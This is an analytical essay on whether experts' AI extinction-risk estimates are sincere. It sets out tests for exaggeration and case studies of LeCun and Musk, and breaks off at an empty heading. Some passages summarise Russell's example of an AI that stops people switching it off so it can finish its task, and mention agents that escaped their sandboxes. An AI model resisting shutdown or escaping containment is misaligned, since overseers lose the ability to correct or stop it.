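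If someone held a view before he could benefit from it, he didn't invent it for that benefit. An exaggerator's view should appear, or become more extreme, when he starts to benefit. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) gives a further reason to trust early statements. In its model, genuine experts gradually learn the answer while quacks never do, and earlier predictions are more credible than later ones. But the event in the model eventually exposes quacks who guessed wrong, and a quack who forecasts extinction faces no such exposure. Early speakers may also have wanted attention, which was available from the start. And someone can worry sincerely for ten years and inflate his estimate in the eleventh, so a long-held worry doesn't show that his current estimate is sincere.

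One test is whether the speaker loses something by stating the estimate. People who believe what they say will sometimes say it even when it harms them, while someone who exaggerates for gain should stop when the losses exceed the benefits. But both are hard to measure. An employee who gives up valuable shares to warn the public loses money but may gain fame, a book contract or the admiration of people he respects more than his old colleagues. A sacrifice is also better evidence of whether someone thinks the risk is high or low than of the number they believe. A campaigner who thinks the risk is 5% might sacrifice a career to say 20%, because he thinks a larger number will save more lives.

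One test is whether a person gives investors, regulators and friends roughly the same estimate, as a sincere speaker should. An exaggerator has reason to adjust the number to whatever each audience rewards. Private remarks are especially useful evidence if the speaker never expected them to become public. But estimates may differ because they answer different questions, and "20% within ten years" doesn't contradict "5% by 2030". A tactful person may also soften an honest view in hostile company. Nor does consistency prove sincerity, because a careful exaggerator will use the same number everywhere, knowing that people compare what he says.

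One test is whether a person's conduct matches his stated estimate. We would expect someone who sincerely fears extinction to make choices that would look odd if he didn't, such as refusing profitable work or paying for safety research. Someone who exaggerates the danger may carry on as before. But working on AI doesn't prove that a worried person is lying. If he thinks the risk is 20% and that his own laboratory can reduce it to 19% by being more careful than its rivals, he has a strong reason to build the technology he fears. Conduct reveals even less about sceptics, because a man who puts the risk at 0.01% will do the same work as a man who puts it at 1% but doesn't let it bother him.

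One test is whether the estimate moves with the evidence. An honest forecaster revises when she learns something, and nobody should be able to predict the direction of her next revision. An exaggerator's revisions can give him away. If he wants to seem a fast learner, he will refuse to change his estimate, as the manager does in Prendergast and Stole's model. If he wants to be different, he will move whenever his colleagues do, to keep his distance from them. But honest revisions are easy to miss when the probabilities are small. Evidence that doubles the odds of extinction raises an estimate of 20% to 33%, but raises an estimate of 0.01% only to 0.02%. Stubbornness is also common where exaggeration isn't needed to explain it. Stock analysts, for example, react too little to their own last error, even though they keep getting new results that could correct them.

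One way to detect exaggeration is to check whether a forecaster's short-term predictions err in one direction. Someone who forecasts extinction has usually also predicted what AI will be able to do next year. If those predictions were consistently too bold, he may be exaggerating the distant danger as well, whereas we would expect a sincere and well-informed forecaster to err in both directions. Five independent errors in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16, but predictions about AI are rarely independent, because one mistaken belief about the pace of progress can skew them all. A sincere person with a bad model would fail this test, so it measures reliability better than honesty. The pattern of the errors can also suggest a motive. Stock analysts, for example, give too much weight to their own information when it is more favourable than the consensus and too little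 when it is less favourable, which looks more like salesmanship than a wish to stand out.

### How weak tests combine

Suppose a listener thinks an outlier is equally likely to be sincere or exaggerating. She applies three tests, each of which a sincere speaker passes 80% of the time and an exaggerator 50% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

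After three passes, the odds are 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6, or about 4.1 to 1, and she should be 80% confident that he is sincere. Two passes and a failure would put her back almost where she began. If she had initially thought that one outlier in four was sincere, three passes would raise her confidence to 58%.

She can multiply like this only if the tests are independent, meaning that once she knows whether a speaker is sincere, his result on one test would not help her predict his results on the others. That is unlikely. Suppose half of all exaggerators are disciplined people who chose a public position years ago and behave accordingly, passing each test 80% of the time. The other half are careless and pass each test 20% of the time. Exaggerators as a group still pass each test 50% of the time, but they pass all three 26% of the time rather than 12.5%. The correct odds after three passes are therefore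 about 2 to 1, or a 66% probability.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. After ten passes, a listener who treated them as independent would calculate odds of 110 to 1 that the speaker was sincere, while the correct odds would still be 2 to 1. She would have ruled out the careless exaggerators, but the disciplined ones behave exactly like sincere people. She would need a different sort of evidence, such as a private diary in which the speaker had no reason to exaggerate.

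The six tests overlap, so a single fact can affect more than one of them. A researcher who resigns over AI risk has both given something up and acted on his words, but this is one act and should count once. A speaker who took a public position early will find it embarrassing to tell another audience something different or to change his mind later. His consistency will then count in his favour when a listener compares what he tells different audiences, and against him when she checks whether he has revised his views.

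The example also treats sincerity as all or nothing. In the contest model, the doubter believed 1.0% and said 0.6%, and hardly any of these tests would detect her exaggeration. They are better at exposing someone whose public view is mostly unrelated to his private one.

### When reporters quote only the extremes

The estimates the public hears can also seem exaggerated when nobody has exaggerated. Imagine 1,000 experts who all report their p(doom) honestly. Their median estimate is 5%, and the estimates form a bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds fall between 1.2% and 19%. Reporters ignore this middle group and quote only the ten lowest and ten highest estimates.

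| | All 1,000 experts | The 20 whom reporters quote |
|---|---|---|
| Typical estimates | 1.2% to 19% | about 0.1% or about 74% |
| Average distance from the median (log-odds) | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The quoted experts are more than three times as far from the consensus as experts in general. A reader who knew how much experts disagree, but assumed that newspapers quoted typical ones, would conclude that the quoted experts were exaggerating threefold.

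This selection would also mislead economists if they relied on newspapers. The highest of 100 honest growth forecasts usually comes from someone whose evidence happened to point too high, so it tends to be an overestimate. *Blue Chip* and the Philadelphia survey largely avoid the problem by collecting forecasts from their whole panels, whereas informal lists of p(doom) figures contain the ones people remember.

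But experts whom reporters select for their extreme estimates may still be exaggerating. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 experts exaggerate, each giving an estimate twice as far from the consensus as their honest one. About 16 of the 20 most extreme estimates would then come from exaggerators. If they increased the distance by only a quarter, about five would. A reader should therefore be more suspicious of an extreme estimate in the news than of an average expert's estimate. How much more depends on how common and how large exaggeration is, and she can't learn either from the quotations alone.

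Reporters choose which statements to quote as well as which experts. If an expert spends two hours explaining why his estimate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, one newspaper's headline may give only the 20% and another's only the 2%. He will then seem to have told two audiences different things. Readers can correct for this by reading complete transcripts and the expert's own writing in chronological order, including statements too unremarkable to be quoted.

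## Is Yann LeCun's dismissal of extinction risk sincere?

### What he has said since 2019

LeCun has said much the same thing about AI and extinction for at least seven years. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published in *Scientific American* in September 2019, argued that people seek dominance because evolution gave them the urge, and that a machine would have no such urge unless somebody built it in. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Hinton and Bengio had not yet begun their public warnings about extinction, so his view was ordinary for a leading researcher.

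By June 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were both warning about the dangers of AI, but LeCun disagreed. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him calling an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* asked him whether people should fear that AI would soon become powerful enough to endanger them, and he said that was "complete B.S." Because the question was about the near future, his answer is weak evidence of what he thinks about the rest of the century. Axios has also quoted him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

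LeCun said "complete BS" again in an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, this time about the belief that language models will reach human-level intelligence (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). Anyone collecting his remarks on extinction could easily include this one by mistake.

In May 2026 LeCun called extinction fears "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. He said some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, applies the phrase mainly to warnings about jobs. On 1 October LeCun told *Fortune* he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

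Eleven days later, at an industry forum in Seoul, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, 박 (2026) presents these remarks as his answer to calls for slower AI development.

### Why he thinks the risk is so low

LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model, which a dangerous agent would need. He explains this most fully in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Given the current state of the world and a possible action, a world model predicts the state that would follow. A system with one can test a plan before acting on it, even in a situation it has never encountered.

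A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word. This works for text because the vocabulary is finite, so the model can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, which contains too much unpredictable detail. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which AMI Labs is developing. It learns to discard the details it can't predict and predicts the rest, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

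In Seoul, LeCun used robots and cars as evidence of the gap between AI and humans. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him saying that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without training. He also said that no car can drive itself in all conditions, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

He also expects AI to improve bit by bit in many fields, which he said in Seoul means that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take control. In 2024 he wrote that somebody needs the first hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone rushes to control machines much smarter than people. If he is right, engineers will meet weak versions of any dangerous system first and have time to fix them.

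LeCun also thinks a very capable machine would not want to rule anyone. The 2019 essay compares intelligence to horns, which an animal may use to fight for dominance but which don't make it want to dominate. He told Manyika that scientists will direct AI systems more intelligent than themselves, as professors direct brilliant doctoral students, and that "we will still be their boss".

The most technical part of his case concerns safe objectives. Since a 2022 position paper he has proposed "objective-driven" AI, which plans by searching for the actions with the lowest total cost:

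total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of every state along the way

The world model f supplies those states. If s is the current state and a is the action, the next state is f(s, a). Suppose someone asks a household robot for coffee. The task cost falls when the coffee arrives, while a guardrail cost rises steeply if the predicted path of the robot's arm passes too close to a person. The robot rejects such a path before moving.

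Language models offer no such guarantee. Developers fine-tune them to make harmful answers less likely, but a cleverly worded request can still get past this training. LeCun acknowledged in Seoul that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them fully. He said building systems that check safety constraints before acting would not be simple, but engineers could do it, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal. He told the same audience that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He had made a similar comparison in 2023, when he said nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one yet.

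### How much depends on today's systems

Much of his confidence comes from a low opinion of current AI, but he told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. At Brown he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

If LeCun thought there was a 2% chance that someone would build AI far beyond human ability in the next ten years, and a 1% chance that such AI would wipe out humanity, his p(doom) for those ten years would be 0.02%. With no deadline, and assuming that someone eventually builds it, the same beliefs would give 1%. These numbers are invented, but if his published figure of below 0.01% covers all time, he must think the risk stays that low even after machines surpass people.

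LeCun's doubts about language models can justify a very low estimate for the next decade, but a very low estimate for the long run requires great confidence in the engineering. AMI Labs makes this issue more pressing, because if its world models work, machines will gain the ability to plan, and he is so relaxed about today's machines because they lack it.

Other people share some of LeCun's doubts about current AI without dismissing extinction risk. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. LeCun went further and said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. Yet Hassabis had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in 2023.

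### How his critics answer him

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to the 2019 essay in an online debate with LeCun, Zador and Bengio. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If somebody nearby might switch it off and the robot can stop them first, its best plan is to do so, even if it has no urge to dominate, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

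But engineers would have to write guardrails that cover every serious harm. A planner searches for the plan that best meets its objective, including among harmful plans that the guardrails miss. Suppose it evaluates a million plans, 100,000 of them harmful, and the guardrails catch 99.9% of the harmful ones, leaving a hundred. If one of those meets the objective better than any safe plan, the planner will choose it. A more accurate world model wouldn't help if the guardrails left out that kind of harm.

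LeCun's defence of the rogue agents has the same weakness. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed their sandboxes. But Russell's robot is also doing what it was asked to do. Better sandboxes may well contain today's agents, but they are a less convincing answer for systems that are better at finding software flaws than the people who build the sandboxes.

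The comparison with jets is also only partly reassuring. Engineers made jets safe over decades, in part by investigating crashes, but nobody could investigate an extinction. LeCun's argument therefore depends on gradual progress, which would let engineers learn from small failures before large ones. The incidents of 2026 may be such small failures. They support his view if the labs learn from them and later systems fail less dangerously.

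Bengio, who debated LeCun on stage in Toronto in June 2023, raised another problem in his essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* that year. He argued that some people might deliberately give a powerful AI harmful goals. Safe objectives protect everyone only if everyone who can build or run such a system uses them.

Hinton responded on X that LeCun could put the risk of takeover so low only by giving great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of many equally qualified experts.

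LeCun does give a reason for discounting his colleagues' opinions. He told Axios that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon, and at Brown he said that for 70 years AI had always proved harder than people thought. This is a fair reason to discount their predictions about timing. But it has little bearing on whether people could control such machines once they existed, so it doesn't justify ignoring their views on that question.

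But some eminent researchers share LeCun's view of the debate. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf's (2026) interview for *Libération*, Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". Jordan now works at a French public research institute and treats AI mainly as an economic and social phenomenon. His example shows that an expert can reach a view close to LeCun's without founding a company on it.

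### His incentives at Meta and AMI Labs

While LeCun worked at Meta, the company had a clear interest in low estimates of the risk. From 2023 it released its Llama language models for others to download, and a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. The risk of catastrophe is one of the main arguments for restricting such releases. In 2024 both Meta and LeCun opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm.

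But LeCun's dismissal of the takeover scenario predates Llama by more than three years. He also seems to have reasons for favouring openness beyond Meta's strategy. He told Manyika that researchers who keep their work secret can fool themselves, because nobody outside checks it. He accepted that safety or geopolitics might justify holding back some research, but warned that secrecy slows down those who practise it.

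LeCun also said things that can't have helped Meta. In February 2023, the month Meta announced the first Llama model, he wrote that language models were an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI, and he kept saying so while the company spent heavily on them. An executive who only wanted to please Meta would have praised its main AI product. His criticism is good evidence that he means what he says about language models, but weaker evidence that he is sincere about extinction risk, where his opinion and Meta's interest coincided.

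LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and his incentives changed. Smith (2025) reported in December that his new company, AMI Labs, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion before it had launched. By April 2026 it had raised more than $1 billion, as Brown University noted. The company aims its technology at industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare, according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*. LeCun's pitch is that current AI falls short in running physical things. In July he explained at a conference why he had left Meta to work on world models, and Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end.

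LeCun's charge that AI chief executives have a "vested interest" also applies to him. He gains when people think his rivals' products are weak, because customers and investors who believe that language models will soon do everything have less reason to pay for an alternative. His stake doesn't make him wrong, but he can't ask listeners to disregard other executives for having a stake while exempting himself.

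His stake in what people believe about extinction is less clear. Someone selling world models could profit from making language models sound frightening, because he could then offer a safe replacement. LeCun has sometimes come close to this. At Brown he said that agents unable to predict the outcome of their actions "might be dangerous", and in Seoul he asked how anyone could make sure such a system would act safely. But when *Fortune* asked him about agents that had escaped their controls, he expressed "zero concerns". Commercial exaggeration doesn't explain that answer well, because expressing alarm could have helped him promote world models.

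LeCun may have a more generous reason to overstate his confidence. He believes that talk of extinction harms young people and frightens the public. Someone who thinks that might say "not at all" when he privately means "very little". Angelo cites a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year earlier. But Angelo also notes that nobody has measured how warnings about jobs affect high-school students.

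### How his predictions have turned out

LeCun has made several predictions about language models that people can already check. Those below come from Lex Fridman's podcast (the earliest), LeCun's lectures (2023), the *Financial Times* (May 2024) and a discussion at Davos (January 2025).

| Date | Claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | However large it is, a model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong; chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023 |
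| 2023 | Errors build up with every word, so long answers will go wrong unless developers redesign the models | Mostly wrong; models now write long proofs and programs, with help from new training methods |
| May 2024 | Language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" | Wrong for mathematics and software; disputed elsewhere |
| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Still open, but leading systems remain built around them |
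| October 2026 | Robots lag far behind a 10-year-old at everyday physical tasks | Right so far |

The 2023 claim came with a formula. If every word carries a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n words stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one word in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has a chance of about one in 22,000. The arithmetic is correct, but a model can often recover from a mistake. If it corrects 999 of every 1,000 errors, the effective error rate falls to one in a million, and a 10,000-word answer has a 99% chance of being right. Developers have since trained models to check their work and try again.

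LeCun can fairly reply that he always said machines would need to search for answers and test them. He told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). By that definition, the successes of 2025 and 2026 partly support him. But it also makes his claim very hard to refute, since he can always attribute a success to whatever developers have added to the language model. The companies he criticises sell the whole system, so investors who took his warnings as a forecast of what those companies could achieve would have been misled.

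He has also been right about important things. For years he championed self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels. Language models became its greatest success. He told Manyika that he had expected the breakthrough to come from video and was surprised by how well simple prediction worked on text. Someone protecting a reputation for foresight might not have admitted that.

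LeCun's mistakes about language models have all been underestimates, probably because he believes that a system can't learn much about the world from text alone. They are at least as consistent with sincere belief in a mistaken theory as with showmanship. Whether or not he is sincere, they are a reason to give his estimate of extinction risk less weight, because it relies on the same theory.

### Does he change his mind?

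LeCun has changed his view of some AI abilities. In 2024 he said that language models could not reason, but in May 2026 he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. 金融界 also reports that he acknowledged AI can prove mathematical theorems.

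The exception was hard to avoid because language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Still, his theory can explain it. As he told Manyika, a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own attempts and learn from the results. For most other questions, developers need people to judge the answers, and there are always more questions than people can mark.

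Mathematics and software are awkward exceptions for LeCun, who expects slow and manageable progress, because AI research consists largely of both. If AI systems become very good at improving AI software, progress could speed up in the field where he has conceded most. Hacking is also a software skill, and an attacker can check automatically whether an attack has worked. LeCun expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders have greater resources and can share what they learn more openly.

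He would probably reply that AI research needs new concepts, and that no automatic test can identify a good one. He told Manyika that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". This defence has weakened since AI systems began settling old problems in mathematics, some of which also needed new ideas.

None of these concessions has visibly changed what LeCun says about extinction. If the weakness of current systems is one of his main reasons for calm, stronger systems should make him a little less calm. Perhaps they have, but he gives no dated probabilities, so nobody can tell whether he has honestly revised his view a little or refused to revise it.

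LeCun's stubbornness about extinction risk is consistent with the models of reputation. In Prendergast and Stole's model, a manager takes a bold position early and then resists new evidence. LeCun has roughly followed this pattern, except that his position wasn't bold in 2019, when most leading researchers would have agreed with him.

This also counts against the idea that he disagrees in order to be the only expert of his kind. In Effinger and Polborn's model, the dissenter chooses a side after seeing what a prominent colleague has said. LeCun held his view before his colleagues abandoned it, so he didn't adopt it to be the exception, though he may enjoy being one now and certainly gets interviews because of it.

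### Does the tone serve a purpose?

LeCun's insults attract more attention than his arguments. In the *Fortune* interview he called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and described effective altruism, a movement whose followers often work on AI risk, as "super toxic". Edwards (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun*, put both words about Amodei in the headline of *Fortune*'s morning newsletter. A day later, the Argentine outlet El Destape covered the quarrel under the headline *Está delirando* (2026), which means "he is delirious".

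The insults may also help LeCun's company, AMI Labs, which competes with Anthropic for researchers and investors. Calling Anthropic's chief executive deluded does LeCun little harm among people who already doubt the company. He also risks less by insulting an executive than by insulting Hinton or Bengio, whose scientific standing matches his own. That fits Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's prediction that an expert gains more by clashing with someone of lower standing, although LeCun may just be kinder to Hinton and Bengio because they are old friends.

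But LeCun talked like this before he had a company to promote. While still at Meta, he called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", The Decoder reported. His rudeness also extends beyond rivals to his own work, since he began his lecture at Brown with "AI sucks". Bluntness appears to be a habit, and he has little reason to drop it because it brings him publicity.

LeCun's tone makes his position sound more certain than his reasoning does. According to 박, he said in Seoul that a sudden takeover by a superhuman AI cannot happen. At the same event, he conceded that building reliable safety constraints into future systems would not be simple. An engineer who expects a hard problem should leave some room for failure. LeCun usually does so in his technical explanations, but he leaves almost none in his remarks about extinction.

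### How sincere is he likely to be?

It is about 90% likely that LeCun sincerely thinks the risk is well below 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers. He took his position before he had Llama or AMI Labs to defend, and kept it after he changed employers and his closest peers came to disagree with him. He has also given similar reasons to students, journalists, scientists and industrialists.

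It is much less clear whether LeCun is as certain as he sounds. There is perhaps a 60% chance that he privately has more doubt than phrases such as "at all" suggest. He may exaggerate because he wants to reassure people, enjoys a fight or simply talks that way. Such exaggeration could turn a private estimate of 0.5% into a public zero, but both figures would put him on the same side of the consensus.

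A private message in which LeCun put the risk at several percent would be strong evidence that he exaggerates. So would a sudden claim from him that language models threaten humanity, made just as AMI Labs began selling a safer alternative. If the leading AI systems are still built around language models in 2030, or if robots that use them master household tasks without special training, he will have to revise his theory or explain why he hasn't. His sincerity would be easier to judge if he gave a probability of extinction by a specific date now, and later said how much each of those results had changed it.

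## Is Elon Musk's estimate of extinction risk sincere?

There is much more evidence about Musk than about LeCun. He has spent his own money on reducing the danger from AI, co-founded one AI lab because of that danger, and then started another. His lawsuit against OpenAI has also made many of his private emails public.

### From "summoning the demon" to "enjoy the ride"

Musk gave his best-known warning while answering an audience question at an MIT aerospace event on 24 October 2014, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He asked for "some regulatory oversight" and described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, according to CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks. He gave no probability. In May 2023 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that AI had a small but nonzero chance of annihilating humanity. His first widely reported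 percentage came in March 2024.

| Date | Setting | The bad outcome | The good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit, a conference for entrepreneurs | AI ends humanity: "about 10% or 20%" | More likely than the bad one |
| October 2024 | Investment conference, Riyadh | AI "goes bad": 10% to 20% | "Most likely going to be great" |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "Only a 20% chance of annihilation" | About 80% |
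| March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | Killer robots annihilate humanity within 5–10 years: 10% to 20% | "Extreme prosperity for all": 80% |
| 2025 | X Takeover, an event for Tesla fans | A "not awesome situation like Terminator": 10% | "Awesome": 80%, "maybe 90%" |
| July 2026 | Interview with *The Economist* | "It's not zero" | "Incredible abundance for all", the most likely outcome |
| September 2026 | China Media Group, the state broadcaster | Being "replaced": 10% | Prosperity: 90% |

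The page *Elon Musk*, from the podcast Verdict with Ted Cruz, describes a White House recording about the administration's first fifty days, which supports the March date.

Musk's percentage has barely moved since 2024, but his emphasis has shifted more towards AI's benefits. His optimism isn't entirely new. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, quotes him telling the Riyadh investors that AI would probably be great, and then mentioning the risk. Gigafact's *Elon Musk* reports that he did the same at X Takeover. At Davos in January 2026, he called AI and robotics "the path to abundance for all", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, and in July he told *The Economist* to expect "an age of amazing abundance".

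Musk didn't repeat his percentage in the *Economist* interview. The summary above the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) says he "maintained" a 10–20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, but in the transcript it is the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, who brings up the figure. Musk first replied that there was still a risk and that it wasn't zero. When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, is more careful, saying he didn't deny the risk.

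The September figure is ambiguous. In the Chinese transcript from 陈's *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (2026), Musk gives a 10% risk of being "replaced" (被替代), which could mean anything from losing one's job to extinction. The translator may also have softened what he said in English. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) reported the figure as a 10% chance of a "negative scenario".

Musk also told *The Economist* that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, just as chimpanzees are not in control now. The AI Impacts survey counts permanent and severe disempowerment alongside extinction, so a researcher who held this view might report a p(doom) above 50%. Musk seems to include loss of control in the good scenario. In an October 2026 conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he said he expected a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees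 in a nature reserve, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). His 10 to 20% therefore covers only the cases where a superintelligence is hostile or careless.

His view on whether to stop AI has also changed. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could. Three years later he told Minton Beddoes that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", and that his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride". Someone who thinks AI has an 80 to 90% chance of making everyone rich could reasonably take either position, depending on how they value the lives of future generations. But Musk changed his position without giving a new estimate of the danger.

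### His private emails

Musk's emails are the closest thing to a private diary that we have from either man. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the exhibits that came out during the 2026 trial. In November 2015, while he and Sam Altman were planning the lab that became OpenAI, Musk offered it time he would otherwise have spent on SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". The following April, he asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for an early supercomputer for OpenAI and added that he hoped he was "not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

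Musk didn't yet own an AI lab and had little reason to expect that outsiders would read these emails. But he was trying to win over the people he wrote to, and talk of saving humanity helps with recruitment. The emails are good evidence that he worried about AI in 2015, but they don't show how large he thought the risk was.

Much of the fear in Musk's OpenAI emails concerns DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 message in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and objected to its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had suggested calling OpenAI "Freemind" to convey the opposite. A person can fear a Google dictatorship and still think extinction is very unlikely. Musk has also described an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist"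 for putting humans ahead of machines, though accounts disagree about whether it happened in 2013 or 2015.

By 2017 Musk and his co-founders were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever replied that he had said he didn't want to control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people), but that the talks had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him. Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He had already told his money manager to keep withholding his usual quarterly gift of $5 million.

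These messages make Musk look less selfless without making him look less afraid of AI. Someone who thinks AI could end civilisation and trusts his own judgement more than anyone else's will want to be in charge of it, but so will someone who just likes being in charge. It isn't possible to tell from the emails which describes Musk, partly because lawyers chose the exhibits and OpenAI had earlier published its own selection.

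### Money, the pause letter and SB 1047

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, to fund research on keeping AI beneficial. He then became OpenAI's main early funder. These gifts were small for a man of his wealth, but they are some evidence that his fear is sincere, because someone feigning it for publicity could usually get that publicity for less.

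The open letter he signed in 2023 is weaker evidence. The Institute published it on 22 March, calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March but didn't announce it until July. His new company had nothing close to GPT-4, so a six-month pause would have held OpenAI back while xAI hired staff and bought chips. He might have signed out of fear, but he would have had a commercial reason to sign even if he wasn't afraid.

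Musk's support for SB 1047, the California safety bill that LeCun and Meta opposed, is harder to explain as self-interest. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. When he endorsed it in August 2024, xAI was building one of the world's largest computing clusters in Memphis and would have had to comply whenever it trained such models. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in xAI three months earlier. Musk called his decision "a tough call" that would upset some people. Perhaps he hoped the rules would hurt the leading labs more than his own, but he could have stayed silent without consequence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

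Musk's later positions on regulation are mixed. In July 2025, xAI agreed to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI but rejected the rest as harmful to innovation. *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post from 1 September 2026, includes a summary of a speech at a G20 meeting in which Musk wanted new technologies to be "default legal". Later that month, he told China Media Group that AI safety rules needed international cooperation and suggested a US-China working group. It is coherent to oppose most regulation but want rules for one exceptional danger. However, it was also convenient for Musk to stress freedom at an innovation meeting and cooperation on Chinese state television, where he praised Xi Jinping and Tesla's Shanghai factory.

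### Do his warnings serve to discredit competitors?

Musk's lawsuit gave him a direct reason to make AI sound dangerous. He accused Altman, Brockman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission, and abandoning it would look worse if the technology were more dangerous. On his first day of testimony, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Roytburg (2026). He also testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). He was under oath, but a court can't easily verify how worried a witness is.

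Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, and that Musk, despite those risks, was creating a company "in the exact same space". She added that plenty of people probably don't want humanity's future in his hands, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that the defendants argued his real motive was to gain an advantage for xAI. Musk is also competing in the winner-take-all struggle over AI, which his own expert witness, Stuart Russell, said was itself a threat to humanity.

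Musk was warning about AI before OpenAI existed, so rivalry explains his choice of targets better than it explains his fear. He also doesn't treat every competitor as a menace. He told China Media Group that xAI's latest model, Grok 4.7, was not as good as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and he praised Chinese models. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes him as much less worried about Chinese labs than Amodei is, and reports that he opposes a ban on American companies using their models. If he were using extinction warnings mainly to frighten customers away from competitors, Chinese labs would be obvious targets.

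### How xAI has behaved

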